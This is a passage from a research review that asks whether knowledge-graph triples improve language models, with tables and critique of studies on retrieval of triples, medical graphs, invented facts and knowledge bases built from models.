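| OPT | 13 | 11.8 | 19.2 | 6.5 |
| T0 | 3 | 30.9 | 25.3 | 5.9 |
| T0 | 11 | 22.1 | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| AlexaTM | 20 | 20.9 | 22.6 | 7.1 |
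| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 15.7 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The largest model in a family gains less from the triples than the smallest in 11 of 12 comparisons, which cover four families on three tests. The exception is T5 on WebQSP with Wikidata. Baek and colleagues argue that small models gain more from seeing facts in the prompt because they have less room to memorise them.

Size alone is a poor predictor of the gain across model families, though. AlexaTM gained more than the smaller GPT-3 on every test, despite having three times as many parameters.

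Here too, whether the gain shrinks can depend on whether it is measured in points or as the share of errors removed. On WebQSP with Freebase triples, GPT-3's gain falls from 15.7 points at 6.7 billion parameters to 10.3 points at 175 billion, but the triples remove 28% of the errors at both sizes. With Wikidata triples, the gain shrinks by both measures, and the share of errors removed falls from 23% to 6%.

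Baek and colleagues' control with random triples about the same entities gives a clue to what changes. The total gain splits into the effect of adding any triples at all and the effect of choosing relevant ones:

| Test | GPT-3 parameters (billions) | Random triples instead of none | Relevant triples instead of random |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, Freebase | 6.7 | +6.4 | +9.4 |
| WebQSP, Freebase | 175 | +2.3 | +8.0 |
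| WebQSP, Wikidata | 6.7 | +3.6 | +8.4 |
| WebQSP, Wikidata | 175 | −7.0 | +8.9 |
| Mintaka | 6.7 | −1.7 | +2.6 |
| Mintaka | 175 | −4.8 | +5.3 |

The benefit of relevant triples over random ones is almost as large for the larger model as for the smaller one on WebQSP, and twice as large on Mintaka. The overall gain declines mostly because irrelevant triples harm the larger model more, probably because it answers more questions correctly without them.

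The search also limits the gains, because it often misses the answer. With Wikidata, its top ten triples included the answer for about 64% of the WebQSP questions, while the largest GPT-3 already answered 68% of those questions without the triples. On Mintaka, the search found the answer only 25% of the time, which helps explain the small gains there.

These scores favor models that copy triples from the prompt. Baek and colleagues counted an output as correct if it contained the right entity anywhere, so a model could get a question right by repeating several triples without choosing between them.

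### Checking claims against DBpedia

A more recent comparison also shows a smaller gain for the stronger model, but only slightly. In *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026) had two small OpenAI models label 300 claims as true or false. The claims came from FactKG, a benchmark built on DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia. When triples were provided, each prompt included every triple attached to the entities in the claim, about 37 on average. Accuracy is the percentage of claims labelled correctly.

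| Model | Claim only | With triples | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7 | 84.3 | 12.7 | 6.7 to 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 84.0 | 9.3 | 4.0 to 14.7 |

GPT-4.1-mini gave nine more correct answers than GPT-4o-mini without triples in the prompt and one fewer with them. The gains differ by only ten claims, and their intervals overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that stronger models gain less. The two models are also too close in ability to show much about the effect of model strength.

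We also can't attribute the whole gain to the triples, because the prompts with triples included ten worked examples and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other prompts had only the claim. A fair baseline would have included worked examples without triples.

The gains from triples varied greatly with the type of claim. On claims about whether an entity has a certain property at all, accuracy rose by 34 points for GPT-4o-mini and 23 for GPT-4.1-mini. Such claims are hard to answer from memory but easy to check against a list of triples. GPT-4.1-mini, the stronger model, gained more than GPT-4o-mini on three of the other four types. One of these was claims with a swapped name, where triples lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 7 points.

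Upadhyay and colleagues also counted the answers that changed. The counts match GPT-4.1-mini's overall gain: the prompts with triples fixed 49 of its 76 wrong answers and broke 21 of its 224 right ones. This suggests a simple way to think about the effect of strength:

change in score = (share wrong × share of those fixed) − (share right × share of those broken)

For GPT-4.1-mini, that is 25.3 × 0.64 − 74.7 × 0.09, or about 9 points. If the triples fixed and broke answers at the same rates for a stronger model that gets 90% right without them, it would gain 6.4 points and lose 8.4, so its score would fall by 2. At these rates, triples would stop helping once a model's accuracy without them reached about 87%.

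A real strong model might do better than calculated if it were also better at ignoring irrelevant triples, or worse if its remaining mistakes were harder to fix. But the calculation shows how the same triples could help a weak model and harm a strong one, even if both used them equally well.

On FactKG, training on the task evidently helped more than general ability did. Upadhyay and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a far smaller model, on the benchmark's 86,367 training claims with their triples, and it reached 92.7% on the full test set.

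### Medical graphs that lower scores

Several models in the next study had already passed that hypothetical break-even point. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*, Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) extracted triples from medical paper abstracts and built three graphs, covering type 2 diabetes, Alzheimer's disease, and both together. They gave seven models triples from individual graphs and from combinations of them, and tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The easier set has 100 questions based on the joint graph. The harder set has 110 questions about mechanisms that the diabetes and Alzheimer's graphs share.

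The main measure is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the answer options, so an option that is rarely the right answer counts as much as a common one. The Alzheimer's graph did best, but it raised macro F1 by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other graphs and combinations lowered it by 0.01 to 0.04.

The average hides large differences between models. This table converts the scores to a 100-point scale and shows the effect of the Alzheimer's graph:

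| Model | Easier set, no triples | Change | Harder set, no triples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69 | +5 | 29 | +4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 80 | +9 | 39 | +12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | −18 | 50 | −5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91 | −9 | 39 | +9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 91 | −3 | 60 | +1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91 | +2 | 55 | −1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | −6 | 49 | +3 |

Anuyah and colleagues conclude that small and mid-sized models benefit most from well-chosen triples. The table only partly supports this, since Llama 3.1 8B, the second-smallest model, had the largest loss.

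A model's score without triples predicts whether triples will help it better than its size does. On the easier set, the two models with the lowest starting scores gained, and four of the other five lost. On the harder set, all four models that started below 50 gained, while the rest changed by between −5 and +1. GPT-OSS-20B fits this pattern well, losing 9 points on questions it could mostly answer without triples and gaining 9 on questions it mostly couldn't.

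Some of this pattern may be due to chance. If a model's score without triples was low by chance, its score with triples would probably be higher even if the triples did nothing. The results are averages of three runs on about 100 questions, so chance could affect them a lot.

The result can also depend on the measure. Claude 3 Haiku gained 2 points of macro F1 on the easier set, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 93%. Llama 3.3 70B lost 25 points of macro F1 with the diabetes graph, but only 9 points of accuracy.

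Triples from the joint graph lowered the scores of five of the seven models on the easier questions, even though Anuyah and colleagues wrote those questions from that graph, so it should contain the answers. Those five models already scored at least 83 without triples. They could gain little from seeing the right fact again, and the search also gave them true but irrelevant facts. Newer models would have even less to gain on this set, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99 of the 100 questions correctly without triples.

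### Do stronger models make better use of triples?

*The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the opposite pattern, with the strongest model responding most to triples. The study had three models propose solutions to 100 problems in battery research. Each problem had a graph of 15 to 18 triples that linked the material to how it fails, a possible remedy, the mechanism and the expected result.

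There is no single right answer to such a problem, so they measured how much of the graph appeared in the model's proposal:

triple recall = objects from the supplied triples that appear in the output ÷ all objects in the supplied triples

They calculated this with the real triples and again with random triples from a different problem. The difference was 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.01 for Mistral 7B.

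These numbers don't measure how much the triples improve the proposals. Each output is scored against the triples in its own prompt, real or random, so a model that repeats everything it reads gets a high recall both times and a difference near zero. The weaker models may be doing this. In a smaller check with repeated runs, Llama repeated 86% of the real objects and 88% of the random ones, and Mistral repeated 82% and 83%. Gemini's larger difference would then mean that it is better at leaving out triples unrelated to the problem, which is useful but doesn't show that triples improve its ideas more than the weaker models' ideas.

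The main results also include the share of words in the triples' objects that appear in the output. This share is set to zero when the prompt has no triples, so the reported increase with real triples is the share itself, which was 0.76 for Gemini, 0.06 for Llama and 0.005 for Mistral. Mistral therefore used almost none of these words, yet it used 64% of them in another experiment in the same paper. A difference that large suggests a fault in the main run, perhaps outputs that were empty or that the scoring program couldn't read. If so, we can learn little about the two weaker models from the main comparison.

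Sourav and colleagues also compared models within the same family, which is a better test of the effect of size. Mistral models with 7, 12 and 22 billion parameters repeated 72%, 71% and 68% of the objects in the full graph. The researchers found no simple rule that larger models need fewer triples.

In the only test of quality, a materials scientist rated five sets of proposals without knowing which had used triples. With triples, the average rating rose from 2.4 to 4.0 out of 5 for giving a specific mechanism, but only from 3.8 to 4.0 for scientific plausibility. Sourav and colleagues had picked examples in which the output with triples repeated all of their objects and the output without them repeated none, so the ratings probably overstate the typical benefit.

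### Known facts and invented ones

The studies so far mix questions a model can answer on its own with ones it can't. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tried to separate them in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. A Nature Medicine study in which general chatbots beat specialised medical search tools prompted their work.

They began with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. They tested four OpenAI models of increasing strength with two ways of finding triples. The simple search finds entities that resemble the question and adds the triples around them. In the more elaborate search, GPT-4.1 identifies the entities, writes a database query and corrects it up to twice if it fails or returns nothing. All four models received the same search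 results, so the comparison doesn't depend on how well each model writes queries.

| Model | No triples | Simple search | Change | GPT-4.1's queries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | −2.0 | 72.7 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | −3.4 | 82.0 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | +0.7 | 90.0 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | −1.4 | 92.0 | −0.7 |

No change is larger than 3.4 points, and there is no trend with model strength. Each score comes from 150 to 200 questions and has a margin of error of 4 to 7 points, so a real gain of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. A gain as large as the one in the fact-checking experiment would probably have shown up.

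The full experiment did not show the trend many people expect, in which stronger models gain less from triples. An early pilot had seemed to show it, with triples raising the weakest model's score by 25 points and lowering the strongest model's by 12.5. But the pilot had only eight questions, each worth 12.5 points, so the weakest model had a net gain of two correct answers and the strongest a net loss of one.

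Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then invented drugs, diseases and symptoms, put the made-up facts in a graph and wrote 150 four-option questions about them. Guessing should give about 25%. Without triples, all four models scored between 21.3% and 23.3%. With triples, GPT-4.1-nano reached 98.7% and the other three answered every question correctly, so the gains ranged from about 75 to 79 points.

The same query-writing system that had given no gain on MedQA produced nearly perfect scores on the invented facts for models of every strength. The average gain was still about 77 points when the facts were regenerated with different random seeds.

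In a third experiment, they combined 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease with 80 invented facts in one graph. All four models answered every textbook question correctly without triples, so the triples added nothing. On the invented facts, the models scored between 22.5% and 32.5% without triples and 100% with them.

They conclude that triples help only when the model doesn't already know the deciding fact. The experiments with invented facts strongly support half of this conclusion by showing that models can use triples when they lack the facts, and that stronger models can't make up for missing facts.

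The other half is less certain. In the mixed benchmark, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru chose textbook facts that the models reliably know, so there was no room for improvement. MedQA leaves room, especially for GPT-4.1-nano, which got 29% of the questions wrong. If triples didn't help it, it may have known the medical facts but reasoned badly about the patient. Or the graph may have lacked the fact needed to answer the question, or the search may have missed it. The more elaborate search returned something for 82% of the MedQA questions, but the results weren't necessarily useful. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check which questions the retrieved triples could answer.

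#### Drugs whose names give them away

A fact can be too recent for a model's training data and still be easy to guess. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested this with 13 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training. They asked the models which drug treats a given condition and used other recent drugs as the wrong options. The models got about 84% right without triples.

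The drug names probably helped the models, because they follow international rules and their endings often indicate a type of drug. For example, drugs ending in "-penem" are antibiotics, so one of them is a good guess for a urinary tract infection. The clearest exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, whose name doesn't indicate that disease. Without triples, the models chose it correctly in only 1 of 12 attempts, and adding triples fixed the problem.

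The models may also have read about some of these drugs in training, because researchers usually publish trials of a drug years before its approval. That would explain why they recognised the right drug for Hunter syndrome about 83% of the time, although its name, tividenofusp alfa, offers few obvious clues. Under either explanation, the date of a fact is a poor test of whether a model needs to look it up.

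#### What the clinical study leaves open

All the questions about invented facts are simple lookups. A program with no language model, which queries the graph and matches the result to the options, also scored 100% on the mixed benchmark. So these questions test whether a model can read an answer from its prompt, and even the weakest of the four models could do that. A model's strength might matter more on questions that require combining several unfamiliar facts.

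The triples also did not improve accuracy over plain text. For another 40 invented facts, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put the answers only in written documents. The models scored 20% without the documents and 100% with the relevant passage in the prompt. They also scored 100% when a model first extracted the facts from the documents into a graph. The graph halved the number of language model calls from 80 to 40, because the system extracted each fact once and reused it for a second question. The saving depends on how often people ask about the same fact.

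Both authors work for Samyama, which makes the graph database used in these experiments. They found no gain on MedQA, and this result is more credible because it runs against the company's interest. Their advice to use graphs for private and recent data suits the company better, and they haven't yet tested it on a real private medical graph.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that their experiments cover only facts that the models know well and facts that they can't know. Most of the disagreement about whether stronger models gain less concerns facts in between, which a weak model has half-learned and a strong one knows reliably. The gain on these facts should shrink as models improve, at a rate that depends on the questions. A benchmark about famous people would soon show no gain, while one about a hospital's own records might show a large gain for any model.

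### Missing triples and bad searches

Even a model that needs a fact won't benefit if the knowledge base lacks it. In *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deleted triples from Freebase and measured the effect on three systems. RoG plans a chain of relations and then looks for matching paths in the graph. ToG explores the graph step by step, with a language model choosing each step. G-Retriever selects a small part of the graph and gives the language model a compressed version of it.

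They deleted either random triples or one triple from one of the shortest paths between the entity in the question and the answer. The table gives accuracy on WebQSP, which here means the average share of a question's correct answers that appear in the output.

| System | Full graph | 20% of triples deleted | One link on a path deleted | No triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 76.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 | 50.5 |
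| ToG | 44.2 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| G-Retriever | 53.4 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 29.7 |

Deleting a fifth of the triples removed between 11% and 27% of each system's gain. We would expect roughly that loss if most questions depended on one or two triples. Deleting a single well-placed link removed 43% of RoG's gain and 62% of ToG's. All three systems still did better with an incomplete graph than with none.

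The three systems were bad at working out an answer from other triples when the triple that stated it was missing. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the triple that gives Justin Bieber's nationality as Canadian, all three failed to name the country where he was born, even though the graph still listed his birthplace as London and placed that London in Canada. RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario". A stronger language model might have connected these facts or remembered the answer, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test each system with models of different strengths.

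The search can also fail at its first step, identifying the entity a question is about. In their main experiments, Baek and colleagues gave KAPING the benchmark's entity labels, which a real user's question wouldn't have. When they used a program to identify the entities in Mintaka instead, the share of questions answerable from the fetched triples fell from 40% to 22%. The average gain for the six models they tested this way fell from 7.5 to 4.0 points, and the gain for the largest OPT model fell from 6.5 to 1.6.

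Looking further from the entity only partly solves the problem. Triples up to two steps away could answer 62% of Mintaka's questions, but there are so many that the ranking program rarely puts the right one near the top. When the search failed, the smaller GPT-3 scored lower than it did with no triples.

The choice of graph can decide whether triples help. In *A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on 507 questions from Chinese pharmacist exams. It scored 60.1% without triples. With a general medical graph that covers only part of the exam's material, it scored between 53.0% and 61.1% across six search methods. With a specialised graph that the researchers built themselves, it scored between 63.7% and 74.6% across the same methods.

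A better model can have a similar effect. Qwen2.5, a newer model of the same size, scored 69.8% on the exam without triples, higher than two of the six methods scored with the specialised graph. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored 81.8%. Yuan and colleagues gave triples only to 7-billion-parameter models, so we don't know how much the specialised graph would have raised these scores.

In *Exploring the Role of Knowledge Graph-Based RAG in Japanese Medical Question Answering*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave nine small models triples from the Unified Medical Language System. They scored the answers mostly by how closely their words and meaning matched reference answers. Triples changed the scores of five models by about a point or less. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B got worse, while Phi-4, which had one of the lowest scores without triples, improved by up to 4.8 points.

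One question asked which vegetables people should avoid while taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The search found relevant triples about what warfarin is and does, but most of the models had already learned this, and the answer also depended on knowing which vegetables are rich in vitamin K. Another question asked whether antibiotics work against viruses. The triples for this question included the false claim that bacterial infections are a kind of liver abscess, which also has nothing to do with viruses. The model still answered correctly, using what it had learned in training instead of this claim.

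## Why might triples add little to a model trained on web text?

The main reason is probably that web text already states many of the same facts, and repeats the well-known ones far more often than a training run on triples could. Triples also make up a tiny share of a modern training corpus, express each fact in only one way, and leave out most of the context a sentence would give. Each of these explanations fits some of the results so far, but for some kinds of facts none of them holds.

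### How much of Wikidata is also in Wikipedia?

Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, measured the overlap between triples and Wikipedia text while building KELM, the corpus of rewritten triples that Moiseev and colleagues later used. Their program searched the opening section of each entity's English Wikipedia article for the objects of that entity's triples, under any of their known names. It found the objects of 16.1 million of the 45.6 million triples, or 35%.

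This estimate is low because the program didn't count facts stated further down the article or in other articles. It ignored the relation, so some matches are accidental, but a film has usually won a prize named in the opening of its article.

Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) got a much higher figure in *FactNet*. They searched each entity's whole page, including tables and infoboxes, in 316 language editions of Wikipedia and found evidence for 68% of 1.55 billion Wikidata facts. Human checkers judged about 92% of the matches correct.

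The 68% looks too high, though. Scholarly articles make up 37% of Wikidata's entities, according to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025), and very few of them have a Wikipedia page. If they hold a proportionate share of the facts, at most about 63% of all facts could have a match. Shen and colleagues also report the share of their evidence that comes from the five largest languages as 63% in one place and 44% in another. By their count, only 18% of the evidence is in English, so a model trained mostly on English would have read fewer of these facts.

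So between a third and two thirds of Wikidata's facts are probably also in Wikipedia. Neither study measured the overlap with a full training corpus, but it must be larger, because the web also has film databases, sports results and company pages.

Text covers much more of the information in triples than triples cover of the information in text. *Construction of Paired Knowledge Graph-Text Datasets Informed by Cyclic Evaluation* (2023) describes Wikidata as covering the facts in Wikipedia's sentences "quite sparsely". Most sentences in its dataset match only one triple, even if they contain other facts.

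The best objection to the overlap explanation is that a model may be unable to use a fact that was in its training text. Agarwal and colleagues ran a relevant experiment with REALM, a Google model that fetches documents and extracts the answer from them. They gave the model Wikipedia, Wikidata's triples, or both, with the triples either raw or rewritten as sentences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. WebQuestions is a set of questions built around a knowledge base, and Google-RE contains questions about people's birth dates, birthplaces and places of death.

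| Documents REALM could fetch | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | Google-RE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 38.8 | 40.8 | 67.4 |
| Wikipedia and raw triples | 40.3 | 42.9 | 76.3 |
| Wikipedia and rewritten triples | 41.5 | 43.9 | 80.3 |
| Raw triples only | 21.1 | 42.5 | 63.0 |
| Rewritten triples only | 22.6 | 41.2 | 62.8 |

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) explains that people extracted the Google-RE facts from Wikipedia by hand, and that each fact comes with the passage that supports it. REALM should therefore have had every answer available already. Adding the triples still raised its Google-RE score by 9 to 13 points, mostly because it got more birth dates right (77% with rewritten triples, up from 49%).

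Restating a fact in a short, explicit form can clearly help a model that searches for documents, perhaps because a short list of facts about a person is easier to find and read than a long article. It's less clear that restating facts helps in training. A model that answers from its parameters doesn't search for documents, so a duplicate fact is only one more repetition in its training data.

### The token arithmetic

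The 35.7 million triples in the T5 experiment, at about 15 tokens each, come to roughly half a billion tokens. Alibaba gives a figure of about 36 trillion tokens for the training of its Qwen3 models, released in 2025. Here is how various doses of Wikidata would compare with a corpus of that size:

| Triples added | Tokens | Compared with 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 35.7 million, once | 0.54 billion | 0.0015% |
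| 35.7 million, 100 times each | 54 billion | 0.15% |
| All 1.62 billion statements, once | 24 billion | 0.07% |
| All 1.62 billion statements, 100 times each | 2.4 trillion | 7% |

One pass through the smaller set would supply about one in every 67,000 training tokens, so a visible effect on a general test would be surprising.

But token counts are a poor measure of how many facts a text contains. KELM expresses about 45 million triples in 286 million words, or about six words per fact. English Wikipedia was seven times as long at the time, with about 2 billion words. Most of the text on ordinary web pages is about things a quiz wouldn't cover, so triples make up a larger share of the facts in a corpus than of its tokens.

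The table also shows that developers could easily give triples a larger share of the corpus if they expected a benefit. Even repeated 100 times, the smaller set would take up less than 0.2% of the corpus.

A shortage of triples can't explain the small gains in the T5 results. Triples made up half of the examples in that extra training run, a far larger share than any developer would use in pretraining, yet scores on questions from outside the knowledge base still rose by only around a point or less.

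### How often does a model need to see a fact?

Some facts appear in text far more often than others. Barack Obama's birthplace must appear on many thousands of pages, and a minor wrestler's on only a handful. A knowledge base usually lists each birthplace once.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted, for each question in TriviaQA, the training documents that contain both the entity in the question and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

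Questions with many relevant documents might be easier for other reasons, but the mentions do seem to cause at least part of the difference in accuracy. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, its accuracy fell on the questions those documents concerned.

BLOOM's scores give a rough idea of what a few triples could add. They rise by about 30 points while the number of documents grows a thousandfold, or about 10 points for each factor of ten. If the rise is steady, then going from n mentions to n + k adds

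gain ≈ 10 × log₁₀((n + k) ÷ n)

percentage points. The T5 models saw each triple about seven times. For a fact with 10 mentions, seven more would add 10 × log₁₀(1.7), or 2.3 points. For a fact with 10,000 mentions, they would add 0.003 points. This treats a triple as equivalent to a document and applies one model's scores to others, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, it suggests that the same dose of triples could be useful for obscure facts and worthless for famous ones, and ordinary trivia questions are mostly about things that many people have written about.

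If a fact is nowhere in the text, seven presentations are probably too few for a model to memorise it. Training on every Wikidata triple equally often therefore uses much of the compute on facts that the model has already learned, and repeats the others too few times.

A developer could test which triples a model gets wrong and repeat only those, instead of repeating every triple equally often. So the repetition argument counts only against equal repetition, though most of the experiments used triples that way.

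### One fact, one wording

Text also states the same fact in different ways. One page says that Pulp Fiction won the Palme d'Or, another calls it "the 1994 Cannes winner", and a third lists it under Quentin Tarantino's awards. The triple always has the same wording, "Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or".

Allen-Zhu and Li showed in a 2023 experiment that stating facts in several ways during training can greatly improve a model's ability to answer questions about them. They trained a model on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. When each person had one biography, the model could recite the biographies but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. When each person had five versions, with different wording and sentence order, it answered more than 95% correctly.

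The researchers also looked inside the network for the reason. When the model saw only one version of each biography, it tied the person's employer to all the words before it, such as the birth date and the university, rather than to the name alone. A question gives only the name, so the model couldn't retrieve the employer. Varied versions forced the model to attach each detail to the name, because only the name reliably came first.

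Triples may avoid much of this problem because, unlike in the biographies, only the subject and the relation come before the object. With no earlier detail such as a birth date to rely on, the model has to attach the fact to the name from the start.

Experiments with rewritten triples give only limited support to the wording explanation. Rewording made little difference for T5 or for most of Lv and colleagues' models, and a fixed format didn't stop T5 from learning to answer questions about films. When REALM also had Wikipedia, it scored 1 to 4 points higher with rewritten triples than with raw ones, but when it had only triples, rewriting them gave no consistent gain. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model had adapted to sentences because most of its documents were Wikipedia text.

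None of these is a full test. KELM generally has one sentence for each group of triples, so it replaces one wording with another, and Lv and colleagues varied the wording at only one level of repetition. A better experiment would give a large model the same triples in one wording and in 20, keep the total number of presentations the same, and then ask closed-book questions.

The fixed format of triples does not hurt a model's performance when the triples are in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) gave five models either a Wikipedia passage or a shuffled list of triples that people had written from the passage's facts. GPT-4 answered 75% of the simplest questions correctly from the triples and 59% from the text. All five models did better with triples, including on questions that require combining two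 or three facts.

Dai and colleagues made the questions from those same triples, so the list always contained what was needed and little else, which gave it an advantage over the text. Even so, their results are evidence against the idea that the format itself is difficult for models.

### What a triple leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues give an example that shows how much can disappear. Wikidata records the fact

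(To Kill a Mockingbird, award received, Pulitzer Prize for Fiction)

and their system turned the full entry into "Harper Lee won the 1961 Pulitzer Prize for Fiction for To Kill a Mockingbird." The triple by itself has neither the year nor the author. A model that learned only the triple could say which prize the book won, but not who won the prize in 1961.

Wikidata stores the missing details as qualifiers. For the Pulitzer Prize won by To Kill a Mockingbird, one qualifier gives the point in time as 1961 and another gives the winner as Harper Lee. Agarwal and colleagues kept these details by turning each qualifier into an extra triple, such as (To Kill a Mockingbird, Pulitzer Prize for Fiction point in time, 1961), but experiments that use only the basic triples lose them.

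Qualifiers restore only part of the context, and most statements have none. Shen and colleagues find at least one qualifier on 36% of statements, while *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* reports a fifth. Wikidata can also attach sources to a statement or mark it as deprecated, which conveys some doubt. It has no good place for why the jury chose the book, what critics said about the choice or how the prize changed Lee's life. An article can cover all of this, and a model trained on it learns both the facts and how they are connected.

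When Agarwal and colleagues first trained T5 to turn triples into sentences, it sometimes invented facts that were missing from the triples. They gave it the birth and death dates of Neff Maiava, an American Samoan wrestler, but no profession. Wikipedia biographies nearly always open with the dates and then the profession, so the model called Maiava "an Albanian actor". They reduced such errors by training it further on a small, clean dataset whose sentences contain only what is in the triples. A language model trained on these generated sentences can still learn any invented facts that remain.

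Omissions from triples explain some of the earlier results better than others. They could explain why REALM's score on Natural Questions fell by almost half when triples replaced Wikipedia, since people often ask about things that no triple records. They could also explain why T5 showed no clear gain on the full versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA. But they can't explain small gains on questions that a triple does answer. Those questions usually ask for one name or date, such as the prize a book won, and answering them doesn't require the details that triples omit, such as the jury's reasons.

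### Knowledge bases made from models

If language models already hold many of the facts in a knowledge base, researchers should be able to build a knowledge base from a model. They have been doing this since 2020, with increasing success.

An early demonstration was MAMA, a system Wang, Liu and Song (2020) presented in *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs*. It ran BERT and GPT-2 over all of English Wikipedia and extracted triples using the models' attention weights, which measure how strongly each word draws on each other word. In the sentence "Dylan is a songwriter", MAMA starts at "Dylan" and moves to the later word with the strongest link to it, "is", with a weight of 0.3, and then to "songwriter", with a weight of 0.4. The candidate triple (Dylan, is, songwriter) is scored by the sum of these weights, 0.7. MAMA discards low-scoring candidates and translates the rest into Wikidata's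 terms where it can, so this one becomes (Bob Dylan, occupation, songwriter).

With the largest GPT-2, 31% of the translated triples matched Wikidata, and they covered 17% of the Wikidata facts in the test. BERT-large, which has about a fifth of the parameters, did slightly worse on both measures. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models store more knowledge. However, the models were given the sentence at every step, so the experiment mainly shows that they could identify a fact in text. A closed-book test would be better evidence of what they had stored.

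GPTKB is closer to a closed-book test, because the model has no documents to consult. It starts by asking a model to list facts about one entity, the engineer Vannevar Bush, as triples. A program then picks out the names in the answers, such as MIT, asks the model about each of those, and repeats the process. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describe the two later versions.

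| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | Judged true | Judged false | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 31% | 7% | $3,500 |
| 1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 75.5% | 19.5% | $14,136 |
| 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 94.5% | 2.0% | $6,992 |

Most of the remaining triples, 61% of the first version, were rated "plausible", meaning that web pages were consistent with them but didn't confirm them.

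The rise from 31% to 94.5% exaggerates how much the models improved. The judges and their instructions changed, and version 2.0 gives every entity a short description. Without one, a triple about "Munich" could refer to the city or to Steven Spielberg's film. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, had a language model judge 1,000 triples with and without the description of the subject. It rated 92.8% true with the descriptions and only 80.0% without them, while the share it rated false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. The 80% is probably the fairer number to compare with version 1.5, which had no descriptions. (It is also a rare measurement of what a bare triple omits.)

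A smaller comparison in the 2024 paper is a better test of the effect of model strength. On sets of about 20,000 entities each, web pages confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. Stronger models can evidently write more accurate triples from memory, so they should gain less from a knowledge base of well-known facts.

It is uncertain how much less triples add to a model already trained on web text, for two reasons. First, GPTKB 2.0 has about 2% as many triples as Wikidata has statements, and its developers think it lacks many obscure facts. Second, the model was right 94% of the time on topics it chose itself, and it may do much worse on topics chosen by someone else.

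The topics are also quite different from Wikidata's, and each source has a great deal that the other lacks. Ghosh and colleagues found that people make up about a fifth of the entities in version 1.5, followed by films and companies rather than scholarly articles. In a sample from version 2.0, 37% of the entities weren't in Wikidata at all, and people who checked such entities could confirm that about 90% of them exist.

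Cost may matter as much as accuracy. Hu and colleagues estimate that the first version of GPTKB cost about a hundredth of a cent per correct triple, compared with an earlier estimate of $2 to $6 for hand-written knowledge bases. With GPTKB Studio, which Giordano, Hu and Razniewski released in 2026, anyone can now use a web browser to extract a knowledge base on a chosen topic from a model. Such a knowledge base may be useful for searching or for checking what a model states as fact, but training the same model on it would add no new facts and would repeat the model's mistakes.

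### Rare, private, recent and one-way facts

All of these explanations assume that the model has met the fact in text, preferably many times. For some facts it hasn't.

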